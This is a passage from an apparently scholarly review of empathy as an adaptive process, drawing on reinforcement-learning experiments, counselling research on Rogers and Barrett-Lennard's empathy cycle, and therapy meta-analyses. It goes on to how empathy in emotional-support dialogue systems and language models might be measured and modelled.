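Participants also completed two control conditions of 20 trials with the same odds. In one, they ordered savoury or sweet dishes for a pictured person and learned which kind pleased that person. In the other, they looked for money in one of two closets.

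| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Relieving distress | 74.2% |
| Food preferences | 76.7% |
| Money in closets | 70.5% |

The 74.2 per cent figure is good evidence that people use feedback. Participants could not tell from the troubles which strategy their person preferred, and the researchers assigned the preference at random. Someone who ignored the faces and always offered reappraisal would have been right only with people who preferred it. Participants did better than chance with both kinds of person, choosing the better strategy 78.3 per cent of the time when it was reappraisal and 69.6 per cent when it was distraction. This gap suggests that people also arrived with expectations. Kozakevich Arbel and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the common belief that reappraisal is the better way to cope.

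The researchers excluded 21 participants for too little effort, using criteria that included always picking the same option and scoring below 30 per cent in any condition. A participant who firmly believed in reappraisal and was paired with someone who preferred distraction could have met both criteria, so we can't tell from this study how many people ignore feedback when they try to help. The exclusions probably don't exaggerate the main result by much. Even if all 21 had been paired with someone who preferred distraction and had chosen wrongly every time, the average for participants in that pairing would still have been about 55 per cent.

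The comparison with the closets is less convincing. Accuracy was 3.7 percentage points higher for distress than for the closets, which is less than one extra correct choice in 20 (p = 0.04). As Kozakevich Arbel and colleagues acknowledge, participants may simply have found stories about people more engaging than two identical closets. However, the closet task should also have been easier, because the closets stayed the same while participants had to work out from the text which response was a distraction and which a reappraisal. The study may therefore understate any advantage for learning about people. That advantage does not seem to be specific to distress, as people did at least as well at ordering dinner.

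### Whether participants needed to understand anyone

A participant could have scored well by remembering only the last face, repeating the same kind of response after a smile and switching after a failure. If the two kinds of response produce a smile with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, this strategy makes the better choice 50 per cent of the time on the first trial and 80 per cent of the time on each later one. Over 20 trials it averages 78.5 per cent, which is better than the real participants did. Good performance in this task is therefore not evidence that someone has a model of the other person's mind.

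Kozakevich Arbel and colleagues nevertheless think that mentalising, or working out other people's mental states, may have helped. Their evidence comes from the QCAE, the questionnaire by Reniers and colleagues, which divides cognitive empathy into two subscales. People who scored higher on online simulation, the tendency to imagine how others feel, were more accurate at relieving distress (p = 0.02) but not at the other two tasks. Perspective-taking scores did not predict accuracy with distress, though they did predict how much better people did with distress than with closets. None of the three emotional empathy subscales predicted accuracy with distress.

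The link with online simulation is small. The reported statistics imply a correlation of about 0.19, so the subscale accounts for 3 to 4 per cent of the differences in accuracy. That is more than the 1 per cent in Murphy and Lilienfeld's meta-analysis, but the researchers in this study tested five subscales against three tasks, and with 15 tests a result at this significance level could easily occur by chance. The result is more credible because they had predicted a link with cognitive empathy and none with emotional empathy.

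Oddly, people who scored high on the emotional subscales did worse at finding the money, which made their performance with distress look better by comparison. Perhaps they put in less effort when there was no person to help. The researchers also caution that emotional empathy might matter more face to face, where people can respond with touch and tone of voice, than when someone clicks on a line of text.

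Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) found evidence that people rely more on simple, model-free learning when they are trying to protect a stranger from painful electric shocks than when they are trying to protect themselves. In that experiment, a model is a map of which actions lead to which outcomes, not a view of what the stranger thinks. The result therefore doesn't count against mentalising in more natural situations, where people can learn a good deal about why something failed from what the other person says.

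This distinction matters for interpreting improvement in a dialogue system. A system that stops offering comfort after two bad reactions could score the same over a conversation as one that understands why the woman didn't want comfort. Researchers could tell them apart by testing whether each can predict her reaction to a response neither has tried, since only the system with a model of the woman can do so. Accuracy scores can't settle whether a system that merely follows the learning rule deserves to be called empathic.

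### From a pictured face to a conversation

Feedback from the pictured person is unusually easy to use because the face turns happy or stays sad at once, and a smile always means relief. People in conversation are harder to read. The woman in the funeral example ended by writing "OK, thanks, I'll think of something." A learner that took her thanks for relief would score the outcome as 1 and raise its estimate for the advice that had just failed to help her. The learning rule would be working correctly on a misread result, and more turns like this would make the learner more confident without making it any better at helping.

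The problems in the experiment were also separate from one another. Ben's face was sad again at the start of each trial, whatever the participant had said before, and a good response to the break-up did not change the next problem. In dialogue-system terms, each trial was a single-turn conversation. The experiment shows learning about a person across 20 short encounters, but it would be a stretch to call this a trajectory in which each reply changes the user state that the next reply has to address. A helper's early mistakes can do damage in a real conversation, for example by making the other person less willing to say more, but in this task a participant who made a mistake only missed the chance of a smile.

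What a helper learns with one person may not apply to the next. In *Adaptive empathic response selection is sensitive to multiple dimensions of social interaction* (2024), participants learned which responses worked in one set of distressing situations and then met a second set in which one thing had changed: the person, the person's emotional state or the cause of the distress. Participants who were sensitive to the change would start learning afresh instead of carrying over their old estimates. They were sensitive to all three changes, most of all to a change of person. The researchers suggest that people use the distressed person's identity as their main reference point.

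This is sensible if people differ a lot in what helps them. In terms of the rule, a learner who had reached V = 0.8 for comfort with one friend would go back towards 0.5 on meeting another. A good record with one person is therefore a poor guide to how a helper will begin with the next, though it may help predict how quickly the helper will learn.

### Other kinds of feedback

Learning rules can also describe changes in empathy that do not depend on whether anyone feels better. In *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024), women watched videos of people receiving painful electrical stimulation and rated how bad they themselves felt, from 0 to 100. They then saw ratings that they believed came from another viewer, but that a computer program had set consistently above or below their own. Over the session, the women's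 ratings shifted in the direction of the ones they were shown, and the change persisted when they watched people in pain who had not appeared in the learning session.

Zhou and colleagues used the Rescorla–Wagner rule to model how participants learned to predict the other viewer's reactions. The prediction errors also helped explain the shifts in participants' own ratings, but they depended on the viewer's reactions and carried no information about the person in pain. Participants who saw strong reactions came to judge the pain itself as worse (7.1, up from 6.4) and offered about five minutes more of their time to help, although the pain had not changed. They had learned how much empathy to show, and possibly to feel, but nothing about what would help. A system that learned from raters who reward warm language could change in a similar way.

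*Feedback matters* (Hung, Low and colleagues, 2024) uses "feedback" in yet another sense, to mean the small sounds a listener makes. Seventeen pairs of friends took turns telling each other 30-second stories from their lives, with a board blocking their view of one another. On one visit the listener had to stay silent, and on another could say "hmmm" or "wow". Afterwards the speaker rated the strength of their own emotion from 0 to 10, and the listener guessed the rating. Listeners guessed less accurately when they could respond than when they had to stay silent, but only after sad stories. Being able to respond did not change how strong listeners said their own emotions were.

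Hung and colleagues suspect that deciding when and how to respond takes attention that the listener needs for understanding. They did not measure attention, and the speaker may also have told the story differently on hearing a reply. The study is small, and guessing the strength of an emotion is only a small part of understanding a sad story. Still, it gives reason to doubt that more interaction always means better empathy. Adaptive empathy depends on finding out that a guess was wrong and correcting it, which none of these listeners had the chance to do.

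In *Inter-brain plasticity underlies empathic learning in social interactions* (2022), Shamay-Tsoory proposes a feedback loop in which one person responds to another's distress, then adjusts according to the effect of that response. Decety and Lamm's model lacks this two-person feedback. She also proposes that activity in the two brains becomes more closely coordinated as the loop repeats, especially in a frontal region that responds both when people act and when they watch others act.

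The evidence for the brain part of the proposal is indirect. Studies that record two people at once have found coordinated brain activity during conversation and during hand-holding, where stronger coordination was associated with less pain. But two people may show similar activity simply because they hear the same words at the same moment, regardless of how well they understand each other. Shamay-Tsoory notes that no study had directly examined how the coordination changes over time, and her account of learning depends on that change.

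## What counselling research says about empathy between two people

Counsellors were describing empathy as an exchange between two people decades before the experiments on adaptive empathy. Most of their accounts go back to Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded person-centred therapy, in which the therapist tries above all to understand clients from their own point of view. In a 1957 paper, he listed empathy among the conditions clients need in order to change. He defined it as sensing the client's private world "as if it were your own" without ever losing the "as if". Nook and Zaki (2026) report in *Empathy Regulation in Clinical Science* that the paper has been cited more than 11,000 times.

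### From a state to a process

In 1959, Rogers formally defined empathy as a state of accurately perceiving another person's frame of reference, including their feelings. In *Empathic* (1975), he wrote that he had come to see it as "a process, rather than a state". His new description includes often checking with clients whether one has understood them, and being guided by their answers.

Rogers gives the example of a man in a discussion group who has been making vaguely negative remarks about his father. The facilitator suggests that he may be angry with his father, but the man doesn't think so. The facilitator then asks whether he is dissatisfied, and he doubtfully says "perhaps". When the facilitator suggests "disappointed", the man answers "That's it!" and adds that he has felt this way since he was a boy. Rogers explains that the man was comparing each word with a feeling he could not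 yet name. A rater who scored the three suggestions separately would count one hit and two misses, although the misses probably helped the man find the right word.

Godfrey Barrett-Lennard used the word "process" for empathy before Rogers did, defining empathic understanding as "an active process" in the late 1950s. He also devised the Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire that clients and therapists use to rate their relationship. In *The Phases and Focus of Empathy*, Barrett-Lennard (1993) recalls that the 1959 definition was already somewhat out of date when it appeared, because he, Rogers and others had moved on.

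Both men contrasted a process with a state, whereas Zhang and colleagues contrast a process with a fixed capability. Rogers would have agreed that empathy isn't fixed, since he denied that anyone is born with it. But he also reported that experienced therapists offer more empathy than beginners and that training improves it. He saw no conflict between calling empathy a process and treating some people as better at it than others.

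Rogers reports one finding that fits his new definition badly. In 1953 Quinn found that listeners could judge rather accurately how empathic a therapist was from the therapist's responses alone. Rogers took this as evidence that the therapist, not the client, is responsible for the empathy in a relationship. But nobody could tell whether "disappointed" was the right word without hearing from the man. Listeners who hear only the therapist must be judging something else, such as warmth or a tentative manner. If their ratings match those of people who heard both sides, the second group may have been judging manner too.

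### The empathy cycle

Barrett-Lennard (1981), in *The empathy cycle*, divided empathy into three phases. Before the first can start, one person has to express some of their experience, and the other has to listen, wanting to understand it from that person's point of view. In Phase 1 the listener resonates with the speaker's experience, so that its main features become vivid to the listener. In Phase 2 the listener shows this understanding, in words or otherwise, deliberately or not. In Phase 3 the speaker becomes aware of being understood, which is received empathy. The speaker then usually says more and gives clues about whether the listener understood correctly. Phase 1 begins again when the listener takes in those clues.

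Suppose a man tells his counsellor that his old team congratulated him on his promotion and that he has eaten lunch in his car ever since. She understands that he lost his friends when he took the new job. "So you got the job and lost the people you had lunch with," she says. He is relieved that someone has noticed and starts to talk about one of the friends, which shows her that all three phases have succeeded.

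Phase 1 could fail without anyone noticing. The counsellor might be thinking about her next appointment and say "that sounds lonely" because she says it to most clients. The remark happens to fit, and the client feels understood. Barrett-Lennard would not count it as Phase 2 empathy, because it has no inner response behind it, but the client and anyone reading a transcript might rate it highly.

In another version, she understands him perfectly but asks about his new duties because she worries that mentioning his loneliness will embarrass him. Phase 2 has failed, though he may still go home feeling understood because he assumes she saw the point. If she instead makes the remark about lunch and he hears it as a joke at his expense, only Phase 3 fails. If he then says "I suppose so" and she takes this for agreement, the feedback fails as well, and she will base her next response on a mistake.

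Barrett-Lennard calls these losses slippage and expects measures of different phases to be at most moderately associated. As a rough illustration, suppose that neighbouring phases correlate at 0.6 and that Phase 1 affects Phase 3 only through Phase 2. Phases 1 and 3 then correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the questionnaire for each phase has a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation would be 0.36 × 0.8, or about 0.29.

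Barrett-Lennard cites low correlations between measures of the three phases. Judges' ratings of recorded sessions, which roughly measure Phase 2, usually correlate weakly or not at all with clients' ratings on the Relationship Inventory, which measure Phase 3. Therapists' ratings of their own empathy, a measure of Phase 1, do not agree much with their clients' ratings either. Rogers, however, reports that clients and outside judges agree rather well and that only therapists' ratings differ. He relies on a single project from 1967, while Barrett-Lennard draws on a 1977 review, so Barrett-Lennard's account seems more reliable.

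Low correlations are weak support for the cycle, because they would also appear if the ratings measured unrelated things. Barrett-Lennard replies that the measures are highly reliable and have a long record of meaningful results, but a client who simply likes the therapist will also answer consistently. He adds that a very close fit between phases would make him doubt the data, which makes the prediction hard to refute. A more informative test would be whether neighbouring phases correlate more strongly than Phases 1 and 3 do. The figures he cites are low for both pairs, so they don't show this.

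### Measuring the inner response

Phase 1 is the hardest to observe because it takes place inside the listener. In *Neurosciences, empathy, and healthy interpersonal relationships*, Coutinho, Silva and Decety (2014) reviewed physical measures that might detect it, writing for counsellors. They cover the brain regions involved in emotional contagion, cognitive and emotional empathy, and self-regulation, which are much the same components as in Decety and Lamm's model. They also relate deficits in empathy to most psychological disorders.

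Coutinho and colleagues add the rest of the body, and a second person, to that model. The autonomic nervous system controls heart rate, sweating and other signs of arousal. Sometimes two people's arousal rises and falls together, which researchers call physiological linkage or synchrony. Coutinho and colleagues review evidence for treating synchrony as an indicator of empathy, and discuss its use in psychotherapy and couples therapy.

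Synchrony is a property of a pair of people, and researchers can only calculate it over a stretch of time. Both features make it fit the process view better than anything in Decety and Lamm's review. But a couple's heart rates may also rise together during an argument, so synchrony can't show that either person understands the other. Researchers also can't use it on a dialogue system, which has no heart rate.

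Zhang and colleagues cite the paper for two statements. The first is that single replies and immediate feedback reveal little about the impact of psychological support, but evidence about brain regions and heart rates has hardly any bearing on that. The second is that the effectiveness of empathy emerges "only through behavior unfolding over time". Synchrony unfolds over time, but this doesn't show that a single response can't help. Rogers and Barrett-Lennard would have been better sources for the general idea.

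Zhang and colleagues also cite the wrong journal for the paper. It appeared in the *Journal of Counseling Psychology*, not *The Counseling Psychologist*, as part of a special section on neuroscience that Gonçalves and Perrone-McGovern describe in *Translating Neuroscience into Counselling Practice*.

### Empathy and the outcome of therapy

Barrett-Lennard expected received empathy to be more directly linked with benefits to the client than the earlier phases, because a response the client never notices can have no direct effect. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) provides the main evidence on this, which Nook and Zaki still relied on in 2026. It combined 82 samples, totalling 6,138 clients, and found a correlation of 0.28 between therapist empathy and outcome (95 per cent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.33). An earlier version (Elliott, Bohart and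 colleagues, 2011), with 59 samples and 3,599 clients, found a correlation of 0.31.

A correlation of 0.28 means that empathy accounts for about 8 per cent of the variance in outcome. If empathy scores and outcomes were both normally distributed, 59 per cent of clients whose therapists scored above average on empathy would have above-average outcomes, compared with 41 per cent of other clients. This difference is useful, but whether therapy works depends mostly on other factors.

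How well empathy predicts outcome depends on how researchers measure it. In the 2018 analysis, ratings by clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcome better than tests of empathic accuracy, which compare a therapist's guesses about a client's thoughts and feelings with what the client reports. According to a summary of that analysis on Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site, clients' ratings predicted outcome better than therapists' or observers' ratings. In the 2011 version, clients' and observers' ratings were the best predictors.

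The empathy cycle predicts this ranking, since a therapist's accurate guess can't comfort the client if she keeps it to herself. But we would also expect this ranking if clients' ratings of empathy partly reflected their general satisfaction with therapy. This objection applies less to observers' ratings, though observers may also think better of a therapist whose client sounds hopeful.

The size of the link also varied considerably between studies. One possible reason, according to Nook and Zaki, is that more empathy is not always better. In exposure therapy, clients face what they fear without escaping. A therapist who shares too much of a client's anxiety may offer reassurance to relieve them both, and the client then learns that the fear was too much to bear alone. The client might well feel deeply understood at that moment. Nook and Zaki argue that therapists should share less of the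 client's feeling in exposure therapy and more in motivational interviewing, a method for helping people who are unsure about changing.

As evidence, they cite studies in which therapists who reported more empathy carried out exposure therapy less well. These studies measured empathy by self-report, which is a poor guide to empathic ability. Self-report is better evidence here because the argument concerns how much of the client's fear therapists feel, and they can at least report that.

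### Whether empathy comes before improvement

None of these correlations shows that empathy causes clients to improve. A client who is sleeping well again by the tenth session may rate the therapist as more understanding because of that improvement. Improvement may also make therapists actually more empathic, if recovering clients are easier to follow. Or a third factor may explain both. For instance, clients who can put their feelings into words may be easier to understand and also more likely to recover.

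Rogers answers this by citing studies in which empathy measured in the second or fifth interview predicted later success, before clients had much time to improve. The early timing weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because some clients feel better within weeks and others start out hopeful. Rogers also cites evidence that empathy comes from the therapist and isn't drawn out by particular kinds of client.

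*Successful and Less Successful Psychotherapies Compared* casts doubt on the second answer. It compares six cases treated by three therapists. The same therapist could differ from one patient to another in building a collaborative relationship and resolving impasses. Six cases can't establish how common this is, but they suggest that the patient has some influence on what the therapist manages to offer.

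Ratings from session to session allow a better test. *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?* followed pairs of Filipino clients and therapists and measured the alliance, or working relationship, which is broader than empathy. Departures from a client's own average alliance rating predicted that client's later ratings of session quality, and the same was true of therapists. But neither person's alliance ratings predicted any of the other's later ratings, or their own ratings of overall improvement. The study had too few pairs to rule out a modest effect of one person on the other. Still, the results suggest that some of the link between relationship and outcome comes from asking the same person about both.

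Researchers can get closer to cause and effect by looking at what a client does immediately after a response. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) combines 43 samples, totalling 2,710 clients, to study empathic reflections, which are responses meant to convey an understanding of what the client has said. Over whole sessions, higher rates of reflections went with slightly higher rates of productive talk by clients, such as talk about wanting to change (a correlation of 0.14). When researchers looked only at the client's next turn after a reflection, the correlation was −0.01.

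Both figures are compatible with zero. If the difference is real, it points to reverse causation, because clients who are already talking productively would give therapists more to reflect. Elliott and colleagues think reverse or circular causation has probably inflated the higher figure.

Across all the studies, the presence or number of reflections had virtually no relation to their effectiveness, whether researchers measured effectiveness during the session, after it or at the end of therapy. The estimate may be a little too low, because any result reported only as not significant was counted as a correlation of zero. Even so, the number of empathic-sounding remarks is a poor measure of how much counselling helps.

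Single replies may still matter. The studies counted reflections regardless of how well the therapist carried them out, so the effects of perceptive and clumsy ones could have cancelled each other out. Elliott and colleagues found no quantitative research that separated the two. Their result is a reason not to score replies by type, but it isn't evidence against scoring them by quality.

The most direct test of causation would be to train randomly chosen therapists in empathy and see whether their clients did better than other therapists' clients. Existing training programmes generally improve therapists' empathy skills, but Elliott and colleagues report that the effect on clients is unknown.

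### Rupture and repair

Therapists seem to follow their clients' feelings reasonably well. *The valence of client and therapist language reflects symptom changes* cites research in which therapists accurately tracked clients' positive and negative emotions, and the therapists' own emotions varied with their clients'. But therapists also make mistakes, which can lead to a strain or breakdown in the relationship. This is called a rupture, and the work of restoring the relationship is called repair.

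Elliott and colleagues reproduce a small rupture from the sixth session with a client they call Paula. Her therapist offered an ambitious and inaccurate guess about the self-criticism behind her feelings of failure. Paula said nothing, sighed heavily, and after another 8.8 seconds of silence said "no". She then gave her own explanation. In a second extract, from near the end of the therapy, Paula worried about becoming too aggressive now that she had learned to stand up for herself. The therapist summed up the balance Paula was trying to strike, and they talked over each other in agreement.

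Paula's therapy had a good outcome, so the failed guess did no lasting harm. Scoring only that reply would have given a misleading impression of the therapy. But one case can't show whether the repair helped her or she would have recovered anyway.

The extracts come from conversation analysis, a method in which researchers transcribe talk in detail, including breaths and pauses, to see how each speaker responds to the last. Elliott and colleagues reviewed 21 such studies of therapy, which together covered about 1,150 segments. In the pattern they describe, the client talks about something distressing, the therapist offers an understanding of it, and the client confirms or rejects that understanding. This pattern resembles the empathy cycle but includes only the steps that can be observed.

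If this is right, a single reply is too small a unit for judging empathy, because the client's reaction is part of the evidence. But a whole conversation may be more than a rater needs. In Paula's case the three parts took about a minute or less, and a rater who saw her answer would know that the guess had failed. The rater would need to read further only to find out whether the therapist made good use of her answer.

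Confirmation is an imperfect test, since clients may agree out of politeness or reject a remark that is true but unwelcome. Elliott and colleagues therefore advise therapists to treat hesitation and lukewarm agreement as signs that they have missed the client's meaning, and to correct themselves. The woman's last message in the funeral conversation is lukewarm agreement. A text-based dialogue system has fewer cues than Paula's therapist, who could hear the sigh and the silence well before the "no".

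### What a measure of empathy has to settle

Researchers measuring empathy between two people have to decide whose judgement to use. Luis, Martínez and colleagues (2023), in *The role of empathy in shared intentionality*, list four options for therapy: outside observers, the client, the therapist, or the agreement between client and therapist. In *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction*, pairs role-played sessions that focused on either emotions or solutions. Therapists rated their own empathy higher in the emotional sessions (58.4 against 56.3 on Barrett-Lennard's scale), but clients' ratings of the therapists hardly differed (58.4 against 58.2). Using only the therapists' ratings would therefore have suggested that the emotional sessions were more empathic.

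Clients are the best judges of whether they felt understood, but not necessarily of whether the counsellor understood them. The man who ate in his car couldn't know whether his counsellor had understood him or had used a stock phrase. Only a separate test of her understanding could settle that. Like an outside observer, a judge model that reads a transcript can assess only what the system expressed and how the user answered.

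Ratings can also depend on when they are collected. Exposure therapy might get a poor rating in the middle of a frightening session and a good one a month later. Researchers often collect only one rating. *A meta-analysis of client-therapist perspectives on the therapeutic alliance* used one assessment of the alliance from each study, mostly from early in therapy, and lists this as a limitation. An early rating may be enough to predict the outcome, if the studies Rogers cites are right, but it can't show change. Rogers also reports that in successful therapies both clients and judges perceived slightly more empathy as time went on.

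Giving credit for recovering from an error is difficult. Suppose raters score the three suggestions in Rogers's discussion group 1, 2 and 5 out of 5, while another facilitator says "disappointed" straight away and scores 5 for each of three responses.

| Way of scoring | Right at the third attempt | Right from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three responses | 2.7 | 5 |
| Last response only | 5 | 5 |
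| Rise from first to last | 4 | 0 |

Averaging the scores for all the responses counts the first two suggestions only as failures, even though they led to the answer. Scoring only the last response ignores any harm the mistakes may have done to the client. Scoring the improvement from the first response to the last ranks a facilitator who was wrong twice above one who was right immediately, so a system could raise its score by starting badly.

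A rating scale from the 1960s by Charles Truax works better here. Rogers quotes its description of Stage 8, near the top, where therapists still make mistakes but offer their guesses tentatively and quickly correct the wrong ones. Therapists can reach this stage by correcting an error well, but making one on purpose doesn't raise their rating. Raters can apply the scale reliably to short excerpts of a session, but an excerpt has to be long enough to include both the mistake and the correction.

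## What it means to call empathy latent

Truax's raters scored what they could hear in a session, whereas Zhang and colleagues call empathy itself latent and apply the same word to the user's state. The word can mean at least four things. A user's state can be hidden from the system talking to them. Empathy can be a latent variable in the statistical sense, a quantity that researchers infer from several indicators. Empathy can also be a disposition that shows only under suitable conditions, or an inner feeling that behaviour might never reveal.

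### A user whose needs are hidden

A man tells a dialogue system that he hasn't slept properly since he started working nights. The system suggests leaving his phone in another room, and he answers, "I've already tried that." He may want a better suggestion or someone to acknowledge how tired he is, but the system can't observe which.

Researchers model such problems as a partially observable Markov decision process. The user is in one of several states, and the system chooses an action, here a reply. The state may then change, and the system receives an observation, here the user's next message, whose probability depends on the new state and on the reply. Each action also earns a reward that depends on the state. Since the system never sees the state, it keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every message:

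b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, and b′(s′) is the new probability of state s′. T is the probability that the user moves from s to s′ after reply a. O is the probability that a user in state s′ would send message o after that reply. Dividing by Pr(o), the overall probability of the message, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

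Suppose the system starts at 50:50 between comfort and advice, and the man's need stays the same. People who want comfort answer a suggestion this way with probability 0.8, and people who want advice do so with probability 0.2. Then

belief in comfort = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

How the next reply should change depends on what each possible reply is worth. Suppose comfort is worth 1 to someone who wants comfort and 0 to someone who wants advice, advice is worth the reverse, and asking him which he would prefer is worth 0.7 in either case. If he is equally likely to want either, comfort and advice are each worth 0.5 on average, so the system should ask. Once the probability that he wants comfort reaches 0.8, comfort is worth 0.8 on average, compared with 0.7 for asking and 0.2 for advice. The system should then write something like "That sounds miserable, especially when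 you're already doing what people recommend." A system that took his words literally would probably have offered another tip.

If needs can change, the belief should also weaken over time. With a 10 per cent chance that the need switches at each turn, a belief of 0.8 falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 before the next message.

The man's message was informative only because the system had suggested something. He would not have answered "I'm sorry to hear that" with "I've already tried that." A system can therefore choose a reply partly for what the user's reaction will reveal. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes UKA, a system built on this idea. UKA keeps a short list, in plain language, of needs the user might have. After each message, a language model calculates how likely a user with each need would be to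 send it, and these scores become the system's belief about the user's need. UKA also simulates how users with each need would react to each candidate reply, and favours replies whose simulated reactions differ between needs.

The published formula differs from the update above in two ways. First, it has no term for the previous belief, so evidence from successive messages does not build up, except when an unlikely need drops off the list. Two messages that each favoured comfort by four to one should take the system from even odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Without the previous belief, the second message would leave it at 0.8. Second, the formula averages the log-probability over the message's tokens, the word-sized pieces that a model reads, which weakens the evidence. If "I've already tried that" counted as four tokens, the belief in comfort would reach only about 0.59.

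UKA's beliefs still carry some information. Xu and colleagues showed annotators a simulated user's actual need and asked which of two inferred profiles matched it better. The annotators agreed with UKA's belief 65 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the underlying model, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In one test with simulated users, UKA averaged an emotion score of 82.9, against 79.2 without user modelling and 70.5 without its store of past strategies. But it still scored 82.5 when the researchers replaced the comparison of simulated reactions with the probability the model gave its own wording, so it is unclear how much UKA gained by choosing replies for what they would reveal.

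The user's need is hidden from UKA, but anyone can inspect how UKA chooses a reply by reading its list of needs, its probabilities and its selection rule. The user's state need not be hidden from the researcher. *EmoHarbor* (2026) stores the simulated user's emotions, goals and view of the situation in a memory that the evaluator can read but the supporting system cannot. Zhang and colleagues describe psychological support as driven by latent user states and then treat empathy as latent too, but the second claim does not follow from the first.

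### One cause behind many signs

In statistics, the usual model of an indicator x that depends on a latent variable is

x = λη + ε

The latent variable η would be a system's empathy, and x might be a rating of how well the system acknowledges feelings. The loading λ measures how strongly x depends on η, and ε covers everything else that affects x. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) add a constant to this equation in *Position* and use it to ask what psychological tests measure when given to language models.

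The equation describes a reflective measure, in which the trait causes the indicators, so the indicators should correlate. If all the variables have a variance of 1 and the errors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56.

In a formative measure, the indicators make up the score. A decathlete's total, for example, is the sum of her points from ten events and does not cause her performance in any of them. The events need not correlate, and dropping the javelin would change what the total means, whereas dropping one of several indicators from a reflective measure only makes the estimate less precise. According to *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025), error in a reflective model is the part of an indicator that the trait does not explain,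 while error in a formative model is the part of the construct that the indicators leave out.

Zhang and colleagues calculate their overall score by combining several metrics with fixed weights, so the calculation is formative. A single trait might still cause the scores on all the metrics, but combining them does not test whether it does.

To support the reflective reading, researchers would first have to show that one factor fits the correlations among the indicators. Three indicators are too few, because three loadings can usually reproduce three correlations exactly. Four indicators have six correlations and only four loadings, so the model can fail. For example, if the loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the correlation between the first two indicators times that between the last two is 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168. The correlation between the first and third times that between the second and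 fourth is 0.48 × 0.35, which is also 0.168. A single factor requires these products to be equal, so clearly different products in real data would count against it.

*AI Psychometrics* (2026) applies other common checks to language models' answers. Each loading should exceed 0.50, and the latent variable should account for at least half the variance of its indicators on average. These checks measure how strong the indicators are but don't show how many causes they have. The four indicators in the example would fail the second check because the latent variable accounts for only 43.5 per cent of their variance on average, even though a single cause produces all their correlations.

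The factor also has to be empathy rather than general ability. Sühr and colleagues point out that scores on different intelligence benchmarks may correlate simply because models trained with more computing power do better on all of them. Ratings of empathy could likewise correlate because some models write better prose. Researchers would have to show that the ratings still correlate among models of similar general ability, and that the factor predicts something new, such as how well a model handles a kind of user not included in the test.

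Comparing groups of models also requires measurement invariance, which means that systems with the same η must have the same distribution of x, whichever group they belong to. Suppose one company trains its models to write "I hear you" more often, without changing how well they follow what users mean. Those models' acknowledgement ratings would then be too high for their level of empathy. There is some evidence that the structure of empathy differs between models. *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced the division between cognitive and affective empathy, but Llama-3 did not.

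It is also unclear what a sample of language models should look like. Sühr and colleagues ask whether a model is one individual or a whole population, since different prompts can give it different characters. They counted about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, many built from a few originals. Twenty variants of one model provide much less evidence of a common factor than twenty independent models would.

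### A tendency that needs the right occasion

A system's empathy may be latent in the same way that a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Many conversations give it no occasion to show. Someone who asks for a soup recipe, for example, will learn little about it. Two systems could also send the same condolences to a woman whose mother has died, and respond differently only after she mentions that she and her mother had not spoken for six years.

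Zhang and colleagues' phrase "policy adaptation" describes a disposition of this kind better than it describes a statistical factor. Such a disposition may have several causes, so its signs need not correlate across systems. For example, a system might be good at detecting that comfort has failed but bad at detecting that advice has failed.

Researchers can study dispositions more easily in language models than in people because they can return to the same point in a conversation, change the user's message and see what the system writes. After the suggestion about the phone, the man could answer "I've already tried that," "Thanks, I'll do it tonight" or "Why does everyone blame the phone?" A single conversation, however long, follows only one of these branches. Researchers may therefore learn more about the disposition from several short continuations from the same point than from one long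 conversation.

### Whose property it is

The same reply can suit one user and not another, so empathy might belong to the user, the system or the pair. Zhang and colleagues took 251 replies that had scored above zero with a simulated user and reversed some of the user's written needs and preferences, leaving the conversation and the reply unchanged. For example, a user might now dislike analysis and prefer everyday language. The score fell in 72.5 per cent of cases and rose in about 24 per cent. The average score fell by 1.22 from 2.61, but the median change was only −0.17, so large falls in a minority of cases account for much of the average change.

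Some of the fall may come from how the researchers selected the replies. If scores contain any random error, a group chosen for scoring above zero will tend to score lower the second time. Scoring the same replies twice without changing the user would measure this effect. But if the rest of the fall is real, the score can't measure a property of the system alone, because the system and its words were the same in both versions.

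If empathy belongs to the user, for example because it consists in feeling understood, it does not carry over to the system's next user, and calling the system empathic is shorthand for its usual effect on people. If empathy belongs to the system, it does carry over. A low score with the next user would then mean either that this score was low by chance or that the first estimate was too high, and testing more users would show which.

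If empathy belongs to the pair of system and user, a system has no single correct empathy score. Suppose system A scores 80 with people who want comfort and 40 with people who want advice, while system B scores 60 with both. The systems tie if half the users want comfort. If 70 per cent do, A averages 68 and ranks first, but if 30 per cent do, it averages 52 and ranks second. Anyone ranking the systems would have to state which users the ranking applies to.

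It seems most sensible to treat fit as a property of the reply and the person together, and the ability to find a good fit with different people as a property of the system. The experiment measured only fit, since the reply stayed the same when the user changed. An adaptive system might have learned of the new preferences and written a different reply. To test that ability, researchers could let the system talk to both versions of the user from the beginning and see whether it did well with each.

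### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for empathy in a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They average the activations separately for two kinds of text, such as empathic and indifferent replies, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction. They can then measure how far new activations lie along this direction. To test whether the direction affects the model's behaviour, they add it to the activations while the model is writing, which is called steering.

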